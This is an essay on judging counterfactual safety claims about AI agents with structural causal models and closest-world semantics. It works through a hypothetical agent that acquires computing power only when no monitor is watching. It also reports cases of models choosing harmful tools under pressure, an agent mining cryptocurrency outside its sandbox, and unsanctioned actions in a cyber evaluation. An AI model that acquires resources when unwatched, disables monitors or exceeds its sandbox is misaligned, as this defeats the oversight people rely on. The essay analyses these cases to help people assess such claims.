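# Structural Causal Models and Counterfactual Claims About AI Behavior

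## What a counterfactual claim about an AI system says

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that may be false. A stock example from philosophy is "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Such statements are harder to check than ordinary reports because the event may never take place. There are two dominant methods for checking them. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis considered the possible situations most like the actual one, out of all those where the condition holds. From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Judea Pearl represented the causes as a set of equations, called a *structural causal model* (SCM), and then changed one of the equations.

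"The system would not acquire resources if able to" is a counterfactual about an AI system. The "if" part, that the system is able to acquire resources, is the *antecedent*, and the "would" part, that it does not acquire them, is the *consequent*. Despite the name "counterfactual", the antecedent can be true, and people sometimes use a counterfactual to argue that it is (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). An assessor can therefore assert the sentence without knowing whether the system can already acquire resources.

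Safety assessments rely on such claims. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model *can* do from what it *would* do if given dangerous capabilities, and argue that most evaluations test only the first. Developers also make broader claims that cover models nobody has built yet. The evaluator METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, lists Anthropic's claim that any model Anthropic trains by its current practices in the near future is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". METR (2025) also reviewed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4, and thought Anthropic's conclusions about the model's propensity for misaligned actions might be overconfident, although METR still considered significant hidden misaligned reasoning unlikely.

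### Why it is not a material conditional

The simplest reading treats the claim about the AI system as a *material conditional*, the "if" of elementary logic. A material conditional, written A ⊃ B, is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. On this reading, the claim is false only if the system is at some time able to acquire resources and does acquire them, so it is true of any system that is never able to. It would be true even of a thoroughly acquisitive agent locked in a box with no network connection, because of the agent's confinement and not its inclinations.

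Rudolf Carnap ran into this problem in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), when he considered defining "soluble in water" as "whenever x is put into water, x dissolves". A wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water was not soluble, since wood does not dissolve. But the definition makes it soluble, because the match was never in water and so never failed to dissolve there. A parallel definition of "insoluble" would make it insoluble as well. The same problem arises for the boxed agent, because "if able, it acquires resources" and "if able, it does not" are both true of it when read as material conditionals.

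Carnap gave up on a full definition and instead proposed a *reduction sentence*: if x goes into water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t. The analogue here would be that if a system is able to acquire resources, it counts as restrained if and only if it does not acquire them. This no longer misclassifies the boxed agent, but it leaves the agent unclassified. That may be tolerable for burnt matches, but it is much less so for a safety claim, because people mostly want to know about systems that have not yet had the opportunity to acquire resources.

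No truth table can determine whether a counterfactual is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pair "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" and "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food". Both have a false antecedent and a false consequent, but the first is false (Joplin was a critic of consumerism) and the second is true. A truth table would have to give them the same value. The truth of a counterfactual must therefore depend on something besides the actual truth values of its parts, and theories differ on what that is.

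An indicative conditional can be mistaken for a counterfactual. Suppose a log shows that an agent rented no servers last night. The log alone supports the *indicative* conditional "If the agent had credentials last night, it didn't use them to rent servers." But it may give no support to the counterfactual "If the agent had had credentials last night, it wouldn't have used them to rent servers."

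### Why it is not a report of past frequency

A more natural reading is that "would not" summarizes a track record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs its cyber evaluations with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 calls these "deliberately permissive conditions". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one such evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. These actions went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

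The frequency of nine in 43, about 21%, describes those particular runs. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard, so its next batch could show a different frequency even if the model stayed the same. To infer a "would" claim from the count, an assessor must also assume that whatever produced the behavior in those runs would operate under the condition the claim is about. The model took unsanctioned actions in some runs of the same evaluation but not in others, which suggests that a flat "would" or "would not" is often too coarse. An assessor may do better to put a probability in the consequent.

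A generalization can hold without exception and still not support a counterfactual, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm noted in 1955. All gold is malleable, and it follows that this piece of metal would be malleable if it were gold. Every Canadian parent of quintuplets in the first half of the 20th century was named Dionne, but it does not follow that Jones would have had that name if he had been such a parent. An AI system's clean safety record could be either kind of generalization, so the record alone does not establish how the system would have behaved in other situations.

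One way to test a counterfactual claim is to create the condition it describes and measure how the model behaves. Sehwag and colleagues give models stand-in tools that simulate dangerous capabilities. In each scenario, a safe tool and a harmful tool could both finish the task, but the safe one keeps returning errors. The instructions warn against the harmful tool, and pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources increases. The score measures how readily the model chooses the harmful tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocuous name without changing its function or the warnings.

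That second result affects what the claim means, as well as how safe the model is. Nelson Goodman observed in 1947 that adding detail to an antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. For example, the match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. "If able to" leaves many details unspecified, and for o4-mini the label on a tool was enough to change the answer. Goodman's puzzle was how to state which background conditions to assume along with the antecedent. Both main theories are partly attempts to solve it.

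### Worlds, variables and equations

A *possible world* is a way things could be or could have been. Under Stalnaker and Lewis's *closest-world semantics*, a counterfactual is true if, of the worlds where its antecedent holds, its consequent holds in those most similar to the actual world.

An SCM is a much smaller object. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

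- a set U of *exogenous variables*, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of *endogenous variables*, whose values the model computes;
- a set F of functions, one for each endogenous variable;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

Each function supplies a *structural equation*, which gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. The sign ":=" shows that the equation runs in one direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, in which Flame := Gas level × Igniter. Turning up the gas raises the flame, but raising the flame by pouring kerosene on the grill and lighting it doesn't change the gas level. An ordinary algebraic equation would not record that difference. Pearl's rule, *interventionist semantics*, depends on it because the rule replaces the equation for one variable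 and leaves the others unchanged.

The grill model has no variable for oxygen, so its equations hold only if there is enough of it. An SCM still depends on Goodman's background conditions, but whoever builds it has to choose which of them can vary. Once the exogenous variables have values, the equations determine all the others, provided no variable causes itself through a chain of equations. The equations and those values together serve as the model's counterpart of a possible world, limited to the variables the modeler included.

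Researchers already use structural causal models to describe language-model agents. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent* (2026) treats the user's prompt, the agent's action, the environment's feedback and the agent's final report as endogenous variables, and the remaining randomness as exogenous noise.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, or *rungs*. For an AI agent they might be:

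1. **Observing.** Among the runs on file, how often do agents with credentials acquire computing power?
2. **Intervening.** If an operator gave agents credentials, whatever their task, how often would they acquire computing power?
3. **Asking what would have happened in a case already observed.** This agent had no credentials last night and acquired nothing. Would it have acquired computing power if it had held them?

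"The system would not acquire resources if able to" can answer a question of the second kind or the third, depending on whether the speaker means future deployments or a particular past run. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower rung usually don't determine the answer to a question on a higher one.

### An agent in a sandbox

A small, artificial example makes it possible to work with exact values, though the behavior in it has a precedent. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training diverted computing capacity to cryptocurrency mining, outside its intended sandbox and without being prompted to. Security monitoring, rather than the training curves, first alerted the developers.

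Suppose an operator runs an agent in a sandbox and gives it various tasks. Some are infrastructure tasks, for which the agent needs credentials to rent computing power. The operator considers these the risky ones and turns on monitoring only for them. Five variables, each 0 or 1, describe a run.

| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| T | The task is infrastructure work | Exogenous |
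| D | The agent's policy favors acquiring computing power when unwatched | Exogenous |
| K | The agent holds credentials to rent computing power | K := T |
| M | A monitor watches the agent | M := T |
| R | The agent acquires extra computing power | R := K and not M and D |

The operator sets T by choosing the task, and training sets D before the run begins. A full SCM also needs probabilities for T and D, but nothing below depends on those probabilities. In the actual case, the agent is working on something other than infrastructure (T = 0), without credentials (K = 0) and without a monitor (M = 0). Its policy favors acquiring computing power when unwatched (D = 1), but it acquires none (R = 0).

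An assessor who has only the operator's logs sees T, K, M and R. D does not appear in any log. Since T and D are the only exogenous variables, just four kinds of run are possible:

| T | D | K | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

R is 0 in every row because the agent gets credentials exactly when it gets a monitor. Substituting the first two equations into the third turns R into "T and not T and D", which is false for any values of T and D. An agent with D = 1 and an agent with D = 0 therefore leave identical logs for the same tasks, and more runs would not distinguish the two agents.

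Both rejected readings miss the difference between the two agents. With K = 1 standing in for "able", the material conditional "if K = 1 then R = 0" is true in all four rows, and the frequency of acquisition is zero for both agents. But the agents differ in the respect an assessor cares about, because the equation for R gives them different values when K = 1 and M = 0, a combination that the operator's rules never produce. The clean record results from how the operator hands out credentials, so it is closer to the Dionne example than to the gold example.

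To say whether this agent would refrain from acquiring resources if able to, a checker has several decisions to make, in roughly this order:

1. Which rule fixes the truth of the sentence, Pearl's or the Stalnaker–Lewis rule?
2. What does "able to" change? It might mean credentials alone (K), or credentials with nobody watching (K and M).
3. Do the causes of the opportunity change too? The agent might get credentials while T stays at 0, or get them because the task is now infrastructure work.
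4. Which data could settle the answer, and with what assumptions?
5. Does the agent's behavior in other environments carry over to this one?
6. Is it possible to rerun the system, or to look inside it for something like D?

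## Evaluating the claim by an intervention

Pearl's rule for evaluating a counterfactual is to replace the equation for the variable in the antecedent with a constant. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) calls this modification "minimal" because it changes just enough to make the antecedent true. The exogenous values stay the same.

The full definition needs a model S, two of its variables X and Y, and a setting u, which gives every exogenous variable a value. (Pearl's own letter for the model is M, but in the sandbox M is the monitor.)

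- The *submodel* S_x is the model S with X := x in place of the equation for X.
- The *potential response* Y_x(u) is the value of Y that solves the equations of S_x when the exogenous variables have the values u.
- The counterfactual "Y would be y, had X been x" is true in S at u if and only if Y_x(u) = y.

The old equation for X must be removed because it may contradict the antecedent. In the sandbox, K := T gives K = 0 for the actual run, so adding K = 1 without removing that equation would leave the model with no solution. Removing the equation also disconnects X from its causes. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) notes that an intervention can therefore affect only what lies downstream of X in a model without causal loops. Pearl offers these "mini-surgeries" as a replacement for the small miracles in Lewis's theory.

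### The verdict in the sandbox

In the actual run, u is T = 0 and D = 1. Suppose "able to" means having credentials alone, so that the antecedent is K = 1 and the safety claim is R_{K=1}(u) = 0. The submodel has the equations K := 1, M := T, and R := K and not M and D. The task hasn't changed, so T is still 0 and no monitor comes on (M = 0). The last equation then gives R = 1, which means the agent would have acquired computing power, so the safety claim is false.

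Now suppose the monitor comes on whenever the sandbox issues credentials, whatever the task. This changes only one equation, from M := T to M := K. The same intervention then switches on the monitor, R stays at 0, and the safety claim is true.

| Variable | Actual run | After do(K=1), if M := T | After do(K=1), if M := K |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
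| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The operator's logs fit both models equally well. In both, T, K and M have the same value in every ordinary run, and R is always 0. The models differ only in what happens when somebody issues credentials for a task that wouldn't normally come with them.

Setting K to 1 is also different from finding out that K is 1. Someone who learns only that a run had credentials should infer that the task was infrastructure work, that a monitor was watching, and that the agent acquired nothing. Pearl explains indicative conditionals as this kind of inference from evidence. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" because they still assume that somebody killed Kennedy and add the antecedent as new evidence. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" because they imagine history with Oswald not shooting and no longer assume that Kennedy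 was killed.

### When some exogenous values are unknown

The calculation so far used D = 1, which an assessor with only the logs can't see. Pearl's procedure for such cases gives a probability, given some evidence e:

1. **Abduction.** Update the probabilities of the exogenous variables from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X with X := x.
3. **Prediction.** Use the modified model and the updated probabilities to compute the probability of the consequent.

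If the assessor already knows u, abduction has nothing to do and the procedure reduces to computing Y_x(u).

Suppose 30% of training runs produce an agent with D = 1, regardless of which tasks the agent later gets. The log for the actual run has T, K, M and R all at 0. Abduction makes T = 0 certain but leaves the probability of D = 1 at 30%, because an agent of either kind would have produced this log. The action step sets K to 1. In the modified model M = 0, so R equals D, and the probability that the agent would have acquired computing power is 30%. This is the same 30% assumed at the start, because the log only determined the value of T.

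Evidence can do much more. Bareinboim and colleagues work through an invented disease to which a quarter of patients have natural resistance. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the others. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and physicians usually prescribe the drug when they see it. Each rung gives a different impression of the drug:

- **Observing:** 74% of patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who didn't.
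- **Intervening:** 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if nobody did.
- **Asking about a known case:** of the patients who went without the drug and died, 2.2% would have lived if they had taken it.

The drug looks good in the records because physicians mostly gave it to people who were likely to survive anyway. The last figure depends on abduction. Only resistant patients survive with the drug, so the figure is the probability that a patient who died untreated was resistant. Without abduction, the answer would be 25%, the share of all patients who are resistant. Abduction lowers it to 2.2%, because most resistant patients got the drug and most of the untreated ones survived.

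For a claim about future deployments, an assessor can skip abduction and average over P(U), but for a claim about last night's run, the assessor needs to use the evidence from that run. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a $10,000 prize for correctly guessing a coin flip. Guessing heads instead of tails makes no difference to the winnings on average, but someone who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

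### Building the model

M := T and M := K fit the same logs but give opposite verdicts, so choosing between them requires knowing how the sandbox works. The operator could read the monitor's configuration, or issue credentials for a harmless task and see whether the monitor comes on. A third possibility is K := M, in which the sandbox releases credentials only once a monitor is running. It differs from M := K only in direction, but the two imply different results under intervention. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* identify one variable as the cause if some intervention on it changes the other and no possible intervention on the other changes it.

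Suppose an assessor leaves the task, T, out of the model. Credentials and monitoring still go together in every run, and without the task to explain this, the assessor would naturally write M := K. The safety claim then comes out true, although it is false in the original sandbox. Omitting the common cause makes a dangerous agent look safe, much as ignoring resistance makes the drug look helpful. An assessor who can't measure T can still allow for it by giving K and M a shared exogenous cause, usually drawn as a two-headed arrow between the two variables, as von Kügelgen and colleagues describe.

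Leaving out D is worse, because the equation R := 0 then fits every log and makes the safety claim true of any agent. By contrast, an assessor can usually drop an intermediate step between K and R, such as the agent's order to a cloud provider, provided the claim isn't about the order. Substituting one equation into the other gives the same value for R.

**Choosing variables.** *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) advises that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, and that a variable's values should cover every possible outcome without overlapping. It also advises that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. This last condition would exclude a variable A for "able to acquire computing power unwatched" from a model that already contains K and M, because A = 1 is incompatible with K = 0 by definition, so no intervention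 could set the two separately.

Some variables are unsuitable for an intervention because they can be set in several ways with different effects. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, which combines a kind that raises the risk of heart disease with a kind that lowers it. The effect of raising a patient's total cholesterol depends on which kind goes up. A variable called "access to resources" would have the same defect if it covered both a monitored account and an unmonitored one. Even "credentials" may be too broad if some keys have a spending limit and others don't.

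Pearl's rule also requires *modularity*, the assumption that one equation can be replaced without altering the others. *Causality in the human niche (2025)* gives the example of a garden hose, which wets the ground when turned on but doesn't change how rain wets the ground. The sandbox might violate this assumption. Suppose the security team starts watching every run by hand whenever anyone issues credentials outside the normal rule. Overriding K then also changes how M is determined, so the model's answer of R = 1 is wrong about what would happen if the operator really issued the credentials. Adding a variable for the override and making it a cause of M fixes this.

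### Agents that adapt

The equation for R is the hardest to hold fixed because it describes the agent, which might learn about the credentials, or go through more training with them, and start to choose differently. A monitor that responds to the task will keep doing so when someone issues credentials.

Kenton and colleagues allow for this by pairing each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, whose value specifies how that variable depends on its causes. For R, the mechanism variable would be the agent's policy. Arrows can run from one mechanism variable to another, so the policy can respond to a change elsewhere in the system.

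In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that goes right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that doesn't know goes right as before and succeeds 30% of the time. The same change is a *pre-policy* intervention in the first case, where the mouse can take it into account when choosing a policy, and a *post-policy* intervention in the second, where it can't.

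Kenton and colleagues use this sensitivity to define agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. To look for agents experimentally, a researcher fixes all the mechanisms except two, varies one of them, and checks whether the other responds. Further tests separate what the system wants from what it merely uses:

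- If a policy stops responding once the system's action has no effects, the system was adapting for the sake of those effects, and the action is a decision.
- If the policy still responds to changes in some variable after the researcher has cut off that variable's own effects, the system cares about the variable for its own sake.

The mouse passes the second test for cheese but not for its position, because it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct structure if agents respond optimally to every such change. A real AI system could fail to adapt through incompetence, and the test would then miss a goal the system has.

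In the sandbox, an operator who adds credentials to a single run makes a post-policy intervention. D stays at 1, and R = 1 as before. If the operator instead issues credentials on every run and keeps training the agent, D may change. Training that penalizes unexplained cloud bills could bring D to 0, and the safety claim would then be true of the retrained agent. The sandbox model can't represent this change because D is exogenous. It would need an equation for how training sets D.

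So the assessor also has to say which system the claim is about. Kenton and colleagues argue that a policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended, because it can no longer adapt, but that the training process that produced it is one. They treat a thermostat the same way, since it won't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, though its designers would have adapted the design. A deployed language model is harder to classify. Its weights may be fixed, yet it can read in its prompt that the rules have changed and act accordingly. An assessor can represent this by adding a variable for what the agent has read and making it a cause of R, which avoids changing the equation for R partway through. The antecedent must then specify whether the agent knows about its credentials.

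*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) refines the definition. It counts a mechanism variable as an agent, relative to a goal and a standard of rationality, if the variable responds rationally in every context that the other mechanisms could create. This condition alone would count everything as an agent, even a rock, because any behavior is rational for something indifferent to all outcomes. The paper therefore calls an agent *non-trivial* only if its behavior, given the same inputs, differs between at least two contexts. Non-trivial agents are the concern for a safety claim, because one run with credentials may be a poor guide to what such a system would do under a standing policy of issuing them.

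### The objection that somebody chose the model

If swapping one equation can reverse a verdict, a skeptic may object that Pearl's rule shows only whether a counterfactual is true in a model somebody chose, not whether it is true. The philosopher Michael Strevens raised a related objection to James Woodward's *interventionism*, which defines causes by what changes under manipulation. According to *Interventionism Defended*, Strevens concluded that Woodward's theory makes causation itself relative to a choice of variables, which he considered unacceptable.

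This problem has already come up in safety analysis. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for actual clicks. They concluded from a causal graph that such a system would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the graph doesn't show where the model of the user comes from. If developers trained it on past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy, and the same graph would support the opposite conclusion about safety.

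Woodward replied to Strevens in 2008 that X is a cause of Y if at least one set of variables, known or unknown, correctly represents it as one. Whether X is a cause therefore doesn't depend on which set is chosen, even though some sets may fail to represent it as one. He assumed that adding variables gives a more detailed account of the same phenomenon and doesn't make real causes disappear. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), Woodward accepts that different variables lead to different causal conclusions, but argues that some choices are better than others and proposes criteria for making them.

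This works better for causes than for counterfactuals. A safety claim can't count as true just because it is true in some correct model, since it might be true in one accurate but coarse model and false in another. Woodward's criteria are more useful here because they would rule out a variable like "access to resources" before anyone used it to evaluate a claim.

In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl says that the model represents someone's *beliefs* about how things depend on one another, which seems to concede the objection. But he also says that structural counterfactuals rest on the mechanisms that govern the world, whereas Lewis relies on an "abstract notion of similarity". These statements are consistent if the model is a set of beliefs *about* mechanisms, and so can be wrong. Pearl adds that a model's structure has testable consequences. If the exogenous influences are independent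 and there are no causal loops, the graph implies that certain variables will be statistically independent once others are held fixed. Checking for these independences can refute many models, but it can't distinguish M := T from M := K in the sandbox, because the ordinary logs satisfy both.

The objection is weak for that pair of models. Both use the same variables, but at most one correctly describes the operator's software, so an assessor who picks the wrong one is mistaken. A single trial with credentials would show which one is correct.

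McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model, even one with the right equations, is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. The equation R := K and not M and D is accurate as long as monitors always work. If the agent could disable the monitor, the equation could fail at K = 1 and M = 1, the combination that made the safety claim true under M := K. Logs and configuration files don't determine whether to take that possibility seriously. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar point about agents: for some systems, whether a causal model reveals an agent depends on which of two equally plausible sets of variables it uses.

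The level of detail can matter in the same way. An *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has one part that picks actions and another that predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor optimizes only for the critic's score, and the critic optimizes only for accurate predictions. Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst who models only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a coarser model, with a single agent pursuing the reward directly, is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. Their approach requires a simpler model to preserve the causal relations of the detailed model it replaces. The same standard could be applied to an assessor who merges credentials and monitoring into one variable. The merged model would fail it in any sandbox where somebody can change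 one without the other.

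## Evaluating the claim by closest worlds

Closest-world semantics relies on an ordering of possible worlds instead of a set of equations, so its user must say which worlds count as close. Stalnaker came to the idea by asking how people decide whether to believe a conditional. In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), he imagines a true-or-false survey that includes the statement "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." Someone who expects the United States to use nuclear weapons whatever China does should mark it "true", so the antecedent doesn't have to cause the consequent.

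Stalnaker's method extends a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A person adds the antecedent to their beliefs, changes whatever else has to change to keep those beliefs consistent, and then checks whether the consequent is true. Since the truth of a counterfactual shouldn't depend on anyone's beliefs, Stalnaker put a possible world in place of the revised beliefs. A *selection function* f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns one world, f(A, w), where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from w. "If A, then C" is true at w if C is true at f(A, w), and false if C is false there. The function has to meet four conditions:

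1. A is true at f(A, w).
2. If A is possible, so is f(A, w). For an impossible A, the function returns an "absurd world" where everything is true.
3. If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
4. If B is true at f(A, w) and A is true at f(B, w), then f(A, w) and f(B, w) are the same world. This keeps the ordering consistent from one antecedent to the next.

The third condition makes some safety claims true too easily. Suppose an agent had credentials last night and happened not to use them. The claim that it wouldn't acquire resources if able to is then automatically true of that run, even if the agent would acquire them on most reruns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, some philosophers prefer a weaker condition that requires only that w be *among* the closest worlds.

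### One closest world or several

Lewis's 1973 theory allows several worlds to tie as closest. If a 32-year-old says "If I were older", no particular age seems to belong to the closest world. Lewis would reject both "I would be 35" and "I would not be 35" as ways to finish the sentence, and accept that the speaker might be 35 and might not.

There may not be a closest world. If a line is actually one inch long, then for every world where it is longer, there is a closer world where it is longer by a smaller amount. Lewis therefore gave a truth condition that doesn't need a closest world. On his account, "if A, then C" is true at w if some world where A and C are both true is closer to w than any world where A is true and C is false. It is also true if there are no worlds where A is true. Stalnaker replied that context usually sets a threshold, perhaps a millimeter, below which differences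 in length don't count.

The dispute over ties affects what an assessor may infer. If there is a unique closest world, either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" must be true, a principle called *conditional excluded middle*. An assessor who accepts this principle and refutes "the agent would acquire resources" can conclude that the agent would not. On Lewis's theory this inference fails, because the agent might acquire resources in some of the closest worlds and not in others. This could easily be true of an agent that behaves differently from run to run, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's evaluation.

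Stalnaker treats ties for the closest world as a kind of vagueness. Several selection functions are then acceptable, and a counterfactual that is true on some and false on others has no definite truth value. If an agent acquires resources in only some of the closest worlds, "it would refrain" is false for Lewis and indeterminate for Stalnaker, so an assessor can't assert it on either theory.

Lewis and Stalnaker also disagree about "might". For Lewis, "the agent might acquire resources" means it does so in at least one of the closest worlds. Stalnaker reads the sentence as "It might be that the agent would acquire resources", which expresses uncertainty about a "would" claim. A safety report that uses the word should make clear whether the agent's behavior varies or the assessor is unsure.

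### Why overall resemblance gives the wrong answer

This leaves open what makes one world closer than another. In 1973 Lewis proposed overall similarity, in the everyday sense people use to compare cities. The philosopher Kit Fine raised a counterexample in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where Nixon presses the button and an electrical fault stops the launch is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the sentence is false if closeness means overall similarity.

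The same thing happens in the sandbox. In the actual run, the agent acquires no computing power. Among worlds where it has credentials, one where its order to rent servers mysteriously fails resembles the actual world more than one where the order succeeds. Judging by overall resemblance, we would therefore conclude that any agent that hasn't yet acquired resources would not acquire them, whatever its inclinations. A clean record would count as evidence of restraint even for an agent inclined to acquire resources.

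One remedy is to ban *miracles* from the closest worlds, a miracle being an event that breaks the laws of the actual world. As *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* points out, this would solve the Nixon problem. Lewis kept miracles but distinguished large ones from small ones. His ranking of 1979, in order of importance, is:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which particular facts match the actual world exactly.
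3. Avoid even small, local, simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match of particular facts.

A world can match ours exactly until just before Nixon presses the button, when a small miracle, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, makes him press it. A second small miracle could then stop the launch. But Nixon would still remember pressing the button, and his fingerprint would still be on it, so the later history would match ours only approximately. Under this ranking, that similarity counts for little or nothing, while the second miracle counts against the world under the third criterion. So in the closest worlds, the missiles launch.

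Some particular facts, however, seem to stay fixed after the change. Suppose someone declines to bet on a coin toss and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" seems true, although it relies on a toss that came after the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lewis recognized such cases and wished he knew why they came out differently. A causal model can hold the result of the toss fixed because the bet doesn't affect it.

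### Five worlds in the sandbox

To apply the ranking to the sandbox, we assume for now that its equations count as laws and that breaking one takes a small miracle. The antecedent is again K = 1. The table compares the actual run with four worlds where the agent has credentials.

| World | T | D | K | M | R | Equations broken | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
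| Stray credentials | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | K's | K, R |
| Failed rental | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | K's and R's | K |
| Different training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | K's | D, K |
| Infrastructure task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None | T, K, M |

Training comes first, then the choice of task, then the credentials, then what the agent does with them. The stray-credentials world matches the actual one exactly until the credentials appear. The different-training world diverges much earlier, and the infrastructure-task world diverges when the operator chooses the task, so both do worse on the second criterion. The failed-rental world matches for as long as the stray-credentials world but needs a second miracle. R is 0 there, as in the actual world, but this adds only approximate match, because the agent's credentials already make that stretch of history different. The stray-credentials world is therefore the closest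 on Lewis's ranking, and because R is 1 there, the safety claim is false.

If the ranking allows no broken equations, only infrastructure-task worlds remain. The credentials then come with a monitor, R is 0, and the safety claim is true.

The stray-credentials verdict also shows why an assessor can't chain counterfactuals together. If the task were infrastructure work, the agent would have credentials. If it had credentials, it would acquire computing power. But if the task were infrastructure work, the agent would not acquire computing power, because the monitor would be on. Stalnaker gives a similar example about J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would be a communist, and if he were a communist, he would be a traitor, but it doesn't follow that he would be a traitor if he had been born a Russian.

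Treating K := T as a law is questionable, since it is only the operator's rule. A faulty script could issue credentials for a routine task without breaking any law of nature. Banning physical miracles is therefore a much weaker requirement than banning exceptions to the operator's rule. But it raises its own difficulty if determinism is true, meaning that the laws and the state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time.

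Dorr, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, considers what would have happened if you had blinked one more time a moment ago. It seems that the distant past would have been the same and the laws would still have been true, but under determinism, that past and those laws together rule out the extra blink. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, says that standard theories must therefore deny one of two attractive claims about what would have been the case if you had chosen differently: that no law would have been violated, or that the universe would have had the same initial conditions.

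Lewis gives up the first. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) gives up the second, arguing that history would have been different all the way back, but typically only very slightly until shortly before the event. In the sandbox, a very slightly different past could lead to a faulty script and stray credentials, with T still at 0. The safety claim would then be false without any miracle. The decision to treat the operator's rule as unbreakable makes the claim true.

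### Writing the ranking down

Someone who says only that the agent refrains "in the closest worlds" hasn't yet made a testable claim. To make it testable, a checker needs to write down:

- what event makes the antecedent true, and when it happens;
- which regularities count as laws, whether these include the operator's rules, and how large an exception still counts as small;
- which facts have to match the actual world, and over what period;
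- which of these requirements takes priority when they conflict;
- whether the consequent has to hold in every closest world if several tie.

Once the ranking has determined which worlds are closest, experiments can provide evidence about them. In Stalnaker's example, someone wonders what the boss would have said to a request for a raise yesterday. The closest world with that request has the same boss, with the same habits, so watching the boss respond to a similar request from somebody else, or asking the secretary about the boss's mood, provides evidence about the answer. Likewise, the stray-credentials world contains the same agent, trained in the same way, so a trial that issues credentials during a routine task would provide evidence about what the agent does in that world. The trial wouldn't show that this world is closer than the infrastructure-task world, because the ranking determines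 closeness.

This lets a developer choose a ranking for the verdict it gives. Swapping Lewis's second and third criteria reverses the result in the sandbox, because avoiding small violations would then matter more than a long exact match, and the infrastructure-task world would be closest. Counting changed facts also gives R = 0, because it makes the failed-rental world closest. A critic of the developer could choose a ranking for the opposite verdict. In the modified sandbox, where M := K, the monitor comes on with the credentials under Lewis's ranking, so the safety claim is true, but a critic could make it false by requiring the monitor to stay off as it did in the actual run.

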